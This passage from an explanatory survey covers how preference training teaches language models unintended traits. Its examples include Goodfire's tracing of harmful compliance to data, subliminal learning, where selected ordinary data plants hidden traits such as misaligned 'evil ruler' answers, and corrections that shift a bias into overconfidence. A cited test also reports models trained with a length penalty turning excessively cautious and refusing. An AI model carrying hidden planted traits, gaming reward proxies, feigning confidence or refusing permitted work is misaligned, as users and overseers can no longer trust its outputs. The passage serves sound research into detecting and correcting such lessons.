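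Goodfire then calculated a similar difference, chosen minus rejected, for each of the 378,000 preference pairs. It ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. Some pair must always come first in such a ranking, whether or not it caused anything, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. Goodfire checked it by changing the data and repeating DPO:

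| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap chosen and rejected | 78% |
| Leave out the four most problematic of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Removing 8 percent of the pairs eliminated well over half of the behaviour, which is strong evidence that many of those pairs contributed to it. Removal is the cleanest of these tests. Swapping the labels also teaches the model the opposite lesson, so the 78 percent figure overstates how much of the behaviour those pairs caused.

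When Goodfire removed that many pairs, the ranking worked better than rankings based on gradients or on GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the responses. It cost about $30 to compute once the direction was known, compared with about $320 for the gradient ranking and $500 for the GPT-5-mini ranking. The other two did better when Goodfire removed the smallest number of pairs.

Tracing identifies influential examples but doesn't fully explain why the model learned from them. Goodfire also found pairs in which the chosen response refused a harmful request and the rejected one complied. These pairs should have discouraged the habit of complying, but the model acquired it anyway.

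### Traits that no reader can see

The methods above depend on some trace of a lesson being present in the text or in a model's activations on it. Such traces are much harder to find in subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "693, 738, 556". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the training data contained no mention of owls.

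Skills can pass in this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters and then wrote answers to ordinary Alpaca instructions. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy by as much as 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8 percent, while answers from a teacher without the skill left it at the base model's level.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a paper with the same title as the notes, propose a general explanation. They start from an approximate regularity in language models:

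log P(response | system prompt, user prompt) ≈ φ(system prompt) · ψ(user prompt, response)

Here φ and ψ are vectors of about 10,000 numbers. A system prompt such as "You really love owls" shifts φ in a particular direction. Every training example has a small positive or negative match with that direction, even if the example has nothing to do with owls. Number lists that a model wrote under the owl prompt tend to have positive matches, because the prompt made those lists more likely.

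One match is too weak to matter, but many can add up, as the gradients toward a shared style do. Suppose each example pushes a model by 0.1 in the owl direction and by 1 in a random direction of its own. After 10,000 examples, the owl pushes add up to 1,000, while the random ones mostly cancel and total about √10,000, or 100. The owl push is a tenth the size of the random push in each example, but its total is ten times larger. Real examples aren't this independent, but the calculation shows why reading them one at a time can fail to predict what a model will learn.

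If the explanation is right, nobody needs to write special data. Selecting ordinary examples should be enough. For a preference pair, Aden-Ali and colleagues measure how much a system prompt increases the model's preference for the chosen response:

score = [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)] with the system prompt − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)] without it

Shetty describes the tests in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The researchers scored a standard preference dataset with OLMo 2 7B, removed examples directly related to the target behaviour and kept the highest-scoring tenth. They then trained models on the selection without the system prompt. One model mentioned an elephant in advice on personal budgeting. Models trained on other selections answered in another language, even though all the examples were in English, and a selection based on an "evil ruler"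 prompt led to misaligned answers.

The method doesn't always work. When Ye and colleagues applied a version for SFT data to eight behaviours, only four of the resulting datasets passed their check. This is consistent with the theory. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect SFT data to work less well because the examples in it point in less varied directions.

### Transfer between different models

Developers may want to use one model to screen another's data, so forecasts need to consider whether a hidden trait can pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences mostly transmitted traits only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Later experiments found weaker transfer between different base models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them,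 a student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports statistically significant transfer between Pythia and OLMo models.

By contrast, the effects of selected preference data carried over to other model families, probably because ordinary language contains associations that many models share, while the link between owls and particular numbers depends largely on one model's internal workings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that a trait's direction in one model reduced the loss most reliably on text from the same model. A screening model from another family may therefore detect the shared associations but miss those specific to one model.

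The same work offers a partial way to predict whether a known trait will transfer through number data. Traits that a direction could not produce in the teacher, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not pass to the student either.

Developers may be able to identify a hidden trait in selected preference data without knowing it in advance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces a method of searching for a system prompt that would explain the data. The method recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait, including in tests across different models.

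## Preventing and correcting unintended lessons

When a forecast or test reveals an unwanted habit, a developer can change the training data, the prompts, the reward or the model's activations during training. Each change reduces how much training favors the habit. How well these changes work depends on the habit, and one that corrects the habit can make something else worse.

### What the corrections have in common

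Suppose cheerful answers win most comparisons in a preference dataset, but the developer cares only about accuracy. Training makes the model more cheerful because cheerfulness helps predict which answers won. The remedy is to "explain away" the trait, as Bhalla and colleagues put it, so that those wins can be accounted for without a lasting change in the model.

| Where the correction acts | What the developer does during training | Why the model has less reason to learn the trait |
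|---|---|---|
| Data | Removes or rebalances examples with the trait | The trait no longer predicts which answer is better |
| Prompt | Asks for the trait | The request already makes the trait likely |
| Activations | Adds a vector for the trait | The vector already makes the trait likely |
| Reward | Subtracts a score for the trait | The trait no longer earns anything |

### Changing the data

If long answers win 60 of 100 comparisons with short ones, deleting 20 of those 60 pairs leaves 40 wins for each side, and length no longer predicts the winner. The deletion also discards whatever else those 20 pairs could have taught. Large-model developers already make such changes. The Allen Institute limited the length gap in its chat pairs, and OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data. Adding examples instead of deleting them avoids this loss. Extra questions with true premises,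 for example, made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true claims about inventors.

Token filtering is more selective. A classifier scores each word for the trait, and the developer excludes only the high-scoring words from training. This suits a habit that consists of a few words, such as mentioning goblins. Formality is spread across whole sentences, so a model can still learn it from a response after the most formal words are excluded.

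Filtering one stage of training may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues removed questionable fan fiction from Olmo 3's preference data by searching for telltale patterns, but DPO still made their model somewhat more likely to write it. The SFT data contained many more such examples. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned to write it from the SFT data, and that other preference pairs then strengthened this behaviour along with related kinds of writing.

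### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and drops the request after training. To keep a model from becoming cheerful, Bhalla and colleagues told it during training to write with "bright upbeat enthusiasm" and frequent exclamation marks.

The reason for this instruction is that it lowers the loss on cheerful text. Suppose a model gives a cheerful opening a probability of 10 percent under an ordinary prompt and 90 percent when the prompt asks for cheerfulness. The loss on that opening is 2.30 under the ordinary prompt and 0.11 with the request. With the request, the model has little left to learn about being cheerful, but it can still learn from the rest of the answer.

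The same idea works for preference pairs. Let A be the log-probability of a response with the request minus its log-probability without it. The DPO loss then becomes

loss = −ln σ(m + λ(A_chosen − A_rejected))

where m is the margin from earlier sections and λ sets the strength of the correction. This works like the length-corrected DPO loss: the more the request favours the chosen response, the weaker the push toward it.

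Because the method teaches the model to associate the trait with a particular kind of request, a similar request after training might bring the trait back. The earlier experiments with flawed code and poisoned recipes showed that a behaviour can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

### Steering the model during training

Developers usually use steering vectors to change what a finished model writes. To prevent an unwanted trait, they can instead add the trait's vector during training and stop adding it afterwards. Like the request in inoculation prompting, the vector makes the trait more likely, and the same loss applies, with A measuring the vector's effect.

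Training can also change how the model responds to the vector. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make a model learn refusal more strongly by steering it toward refusal on the chosen responses, but afterwards the refusal vector had less effect on the model. According to them, the model was learning from the data to refuse less, so training reduced the loss by weakening the vector's influence. Steering toward refusal on the rejected responses worked better, because those responses included refusals that the model was being trained to avoid, and the vector could account for them.

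### Subtracting the trait from the reward

A more direct correction replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs

where s is a score for the trait. The score can be a simple count, such as length, or the output of a classifier that reads the model's activations.

Take the earlier example in which long answers win 60 percent of comparisons, β is 0.1 and the old policy writes long answers half the time. The result of a correction depends heavily on how much the developer subtracts:

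| Amount subtracted for a long answer | Remaining advantage | Long answers under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 98% |
| 0.305 | 0.100 | 73% |
| 0.405 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.505 | −0.100 | 27% |
| 0.810 | −0.405 | 2% |

An error of 0.1 in either direction changes the share of long answers by 23 points. Doubling the right correction produces a bias toward short answers as strong as the original bias toward long ones. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, which reduces the effect of both kinds of error.

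Fein and colleagues avoid having to choose the amount by correcting the reward model's activations. They find a direction for wordiness in the same way as the trait directions used for forecasting, by comparing wordy and concise correct solutions, and scale it to length one. For this direction p and an activation h, the corrected activation is

h′ = h − (p · h)p

A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of its final activations, w · h. The change therefore subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from the score, where p · h measures the response's wordiness and w · p is the weight the reward model gave to wordiness. If the reward model penalized wordiness, w · p is negative and the correction raises the score.

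In tests, the method narrowed the gap between how reward models scored concise and wordy correct solutions, both in the older model that favoured length and in newer ones that penalized it. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly. The method also reduced the penalty on hedging and a preference based on the order of answers. It did much less to reduce sycophancy and preferences between the writing styles of different models, which no single direction seems to capture.

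### A test with planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues compared the four methods on five planted traits: goblin references, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on data that was 5 percent planted, or about 87,000 SFT responses and 13,680 preference pairs for each trait. One model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions. They applied the corrections only during DPO, after SFT had already introduced the trait.

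Inoculation prompting, steering and reward correction reduced the traits substantially compared with uncorrected DPO. Token filtering was less reliable for the broad traits, as would be expected of a method that depends on particular words.

The conditions favoured the correction. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the separate examples that defined each trait's vector, so the correction targeted text very similar to the text that caused the problem. The detectors almost perfectly separated responses with and without each trait (AUROC of at least 0.97). In each planted pair, the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one answered the same prompt neutrally, a contrast that is rarely so clean in real preference data.

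### Formatting habits from real preference data

Bhalla and colleagues ran a harder test on habits that Llama 3.1 8B had picked up from Olmo 3's preference data without anyone planting them there. DPO had increased the model's use of bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. A simple text search can count all five, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

They measured how far each correction brought a habit back to its rate before DPO:

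recovery = (rate after DPO − rate after corrected DPO) / (rate after DPO − rate after SFT)

Suppose 20 percent of answers contain bold text after SFT and 60 percent after DPO. If a corrected run lowers the rate to 30 percent, its recovery is 75 percent. If it lowers the rate to 10 percent, its recovery is 125 percent, meaning it has overshot and fallen below the SFT rate.

Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting in each run but counted all five. Token filtering and reward correction gave the strongest and most consistent recovery, generally with little loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks. Token filtering had done poorly on planted traits such as formality, which are harder to locate than an emoji or a dash. Results also varied a great deal with the tool used to detect the formatting, so a good method doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

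All the methods had strong off-target effects. A correction aimed at bold text, for example, could also make tables and emoji less common. Simple linear classifiers meant to detect one format behaved more like detectors of decorated text in general. Features from sparse autoencoders were more selective, probably because an autoencoder splits a broad idea such as style into narrower parts. They also removed less of the targeted habit, and the same splitting may explain why. If bold text in web formatting and bold text in mathematical notation have separate features, a correction that uses only one will miss the other.

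The ranking of methods partly reflects these side effects. The overall score averages how much each format changed when the correction targeted other formats, so a method that suppresses all formatting scores well. Such a method suits a developer who wants plainer answers, but not one who wants fewer emoji and just as many tables. Bhalla and colleagues ran this comparison on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

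### Refusal, sycophancy and rarer behaviours

The refusal tests used the four models in which DPO had weakened refusal, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The aim was to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Reward correction was the only method that did this fairly consistently. Bhalla and colleagues left inoculation prompting out of the comparison because its results were so inconsistent, often showing no improvement.

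One advantage of reward correction is that it can teach lessons the data doesn't. Deleting pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests can at best keep a model from learning to comply, whereas a bonus for refusal can also teach it to refuse. Bhalla and colleagues could choose how much benchmark accuracy to trade for more refusals by changing the size of the bonus.

The model's general sycophancy was already high after SFT, and DPO changed it only slightly. A stronger reward correction during DPO brought it back to about its level after SFT but no lower, and very strong corrections began to reduce accuracy. The correction had a limited effect because few preference pairs outside the physics questions showed clear sycophancy.

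The four narrow behaviours that the forecasts had found were also hard to remove. Even with the best correction for each, the improvement was statistically significant only for the invented links on sensitive topics. Flattery about physics overlaps with flattery in general and with ordinary politeness, so there may be little specific to it that a correction could target.

By contrast, making a model more playful was easy. Playfulness rose steadily with the size of the reward bonus, but benchmark accuracy fell roughly in proportion. Both results come from an 8-billion-parameter model. Bhalla and colleagues expect corrections to work best when the trait is clearly and separately represented in the preference data.

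### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

A correction that removes one habit can strengthen a different kind of habit. This off-target effect is easy to see if the developer measures the second habit, but it can otherwise go unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution" and tested for it with a length penalty, one of the most common corrections.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses, and the training reward was

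reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A response that was 50 tokens longer therefore lost 2 points when λ was 4 and 4 points when λ was 8. They ran each setting, including λ = 0, with four random seeds, for 12 runs of 600 steps in all. They then tested the models on 1,000 MMLU questions and 1,000 TriviaQA questions, asking for a stated probability with each TriviaQA answer:

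| Measure | Before RL | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

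The penalty worked by the usual standards, shortening responses while MMLU accuracy held steady. But with the stronger penalty (λ = 8), the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly, sounded slightly more certain, and became worse at indicating which answers were right. All three changes were statistically significant. At λ = 4, the changes in trivia accuracy and confidence were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect.

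In the runs without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the starting model's, so RL alone did not cause the damage.

With the stronger penalty, the final model was more overconfident, mostly because it gave more wrong answers. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 43 points, compared with 24 points without a penalty. The fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and the rise in stated confidence accounts for the other 4.

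Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words, so the model earned reward by sounding sure instead. This fits the evidence that reward models penalize uncertain wording. But they did not test whether the reward for confidence became more influential or whether the penalized models declined to answer more often. The explanation also accounts for the confidence better than for the lost accuracy. The size of that loss is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

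Sycophancy did not change significantly. The penalized models abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user about as often as the starting model, which did so 65 percent of the time.

There is some sign of the same problem in a test cited by Lamparth and colleagues. It applied a similar penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their answers still got worse late in training. The remaining fault was excessive caution and refusal, which the penalty did not address. The test included examples of these refusals but no comparison with the refusal rate of models trained without the penalty.

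### Why a fixed set of responses can hide the problem

Developers often test a reward model on a fixed collection of responses that other models wrote. Suppose a reward model gives one point for a long answer and one for a confident answer, and a correction removes the point for length. In the test collection, half of the long answers and half of the short answers are confident. After the correction, both groups average half a point, so the test shows no bias toward length.

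Now use the corrected reward to train two different models, with β = 0.5. Model A starts by writing all four kinds of answer equally often. Model B writes only long hedged answers and short confident ones, in equal numbers. The earlier formula for the best policy gives these results:

| Starting model | Long answers, original reward | Long answers, corrected reward | Confident answers, original reward | Confident answers, corrected reward |
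|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Model B | 50% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

For Model A, the correction reduces length without changing confidence. For Model B, every answer was either long or confident but never both, so the point for length and the point for confidence had cancelled out. With the point for length removed, only confidence earns a reward. The fixed test gives the same result in both cases because it uses the same reward model and the same responses, none of which came from A or B.

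Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version with three properties, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The reward pays equally for all three, only accuracy matters to the developer, and the correction removes the payment for length. At the optimum, the average of any other property changes by

−(correlation with length in the starting model's answers) / β

when each property is measured in standard deviations. Four starting models, here with β = 1, then lead to four different outcomes:

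| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Any change in an untargeted property counts as a side effect, so the third model is a case of substitution even though its confidence falls. If the correlation were −0.5, its confidence would rise by the same amount.

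The fixed test is identical for all four models, so no score computed from it can distinguish the outcomes. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response or adds tests for more properties. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also applies only when the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what training will do by reweighting the responses, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

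A second proof shows that it is enough to measure the average change in true quality and in each unwanted property between the outputs of models trained with and without the correction to tell the outcomes apart. In practice, developers have only imperfect measures of true quality and must decide for themselves which properties are unwanted.

### Published corrections under the same standard

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. In five, quality fell in at least one setting; for two of these, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better outputs from trained or selected models but did not measure enough of the properties that the correction did not target. The other 13 did not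 isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a model's outputs. None of the 30 measured confidence on those outputs.

Many of these corrections may work as intended, even though their success has not been certified. The survey also judges older papers by a standard that its authors devised later. But it does change how one result from the section on length should be read. The developers of the length correction for DPO reported no significant change in win rates at a fixed β. At one setting on summaries, the win rate fell from about 56 to about 45 percent, and Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is significant. Each setting was a single training run, so chance differences between runs could still explain the drop.

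They also tested two published length corrections. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best one before and after correction. The first method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Averaged over five reward models, it cut the size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037.

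But a reward model that picks an answer compares only answers to the same prompt. A correlation across all prompts also reflects differences between prompts, because some call for longer answers than others and may receive higher scores for unrelated reasons. Within prompts, the results were mixed:

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate of the corrected picks |
|---|---|---|---|
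| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For three of the five, the bias within prompts ended up larger than before and favoured short answers. The length-adjusted win rates were all within two points of 50 percent, so the practical effect on these prompts was small. The AllenAI model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

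The second method, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction. It moved the correlation within prompts toward zero for all five reward models and improved the win rate for four, but the win rate with the AllenAI model was only 46.2 percent. Three researchers worked on both papers, so this favourable comparison would be more convincing if another group had made it.

### Checking the trained model's own outputs

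A useful check therefore starts with two trained models that differ only in whether the correction was applied. If training is too expensive, a developer can have the original and corrected reward models each pick the best of many answers, as in the test above, though this only approximates what training would do.

The developer then measures several properties of the outputs, including some that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, because these tend to be connected. Among 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour sycophancy, although the length penalty that Lamparth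 and colleagues tested had no clear effect of this kind. The formatting experiments are another reason to count related habits, such as tables when the target is bold text.

Developers need to measure quality independently of the reward, and one benchmark may not be enough. Testing only on MMLU would have missed the harm from the length penalty that lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 15 points. A difference between two single runs may also be due only to their random seeds, and checking many properties makes it more likely that one will appear to change by chance. Lamparth and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. A developer can repeat the training to see whether an apparent side effect returns.

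Varying the strength of the correction helps diagnose a loss of quality. If half the correction improves the answers and the full correction makes them worse, the full correction is too strong. If every strength makes them worse, the correction is probably removing something useful, such as the detail in longer answers.

The spread of the reward scores also needs checking. A correction that shrinks the spread acts like a larger β, so a habit may weaken only because the model is learning less from the reward overall.

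Finally, the same correction needs testing on at least two starting models from different families, because Models A and B responded differently to an identical reward. The results cover only the properties measured, so a model that passes checks for length, confidence and sycophancy could still have begun to refuse more often or to invent supporting details.
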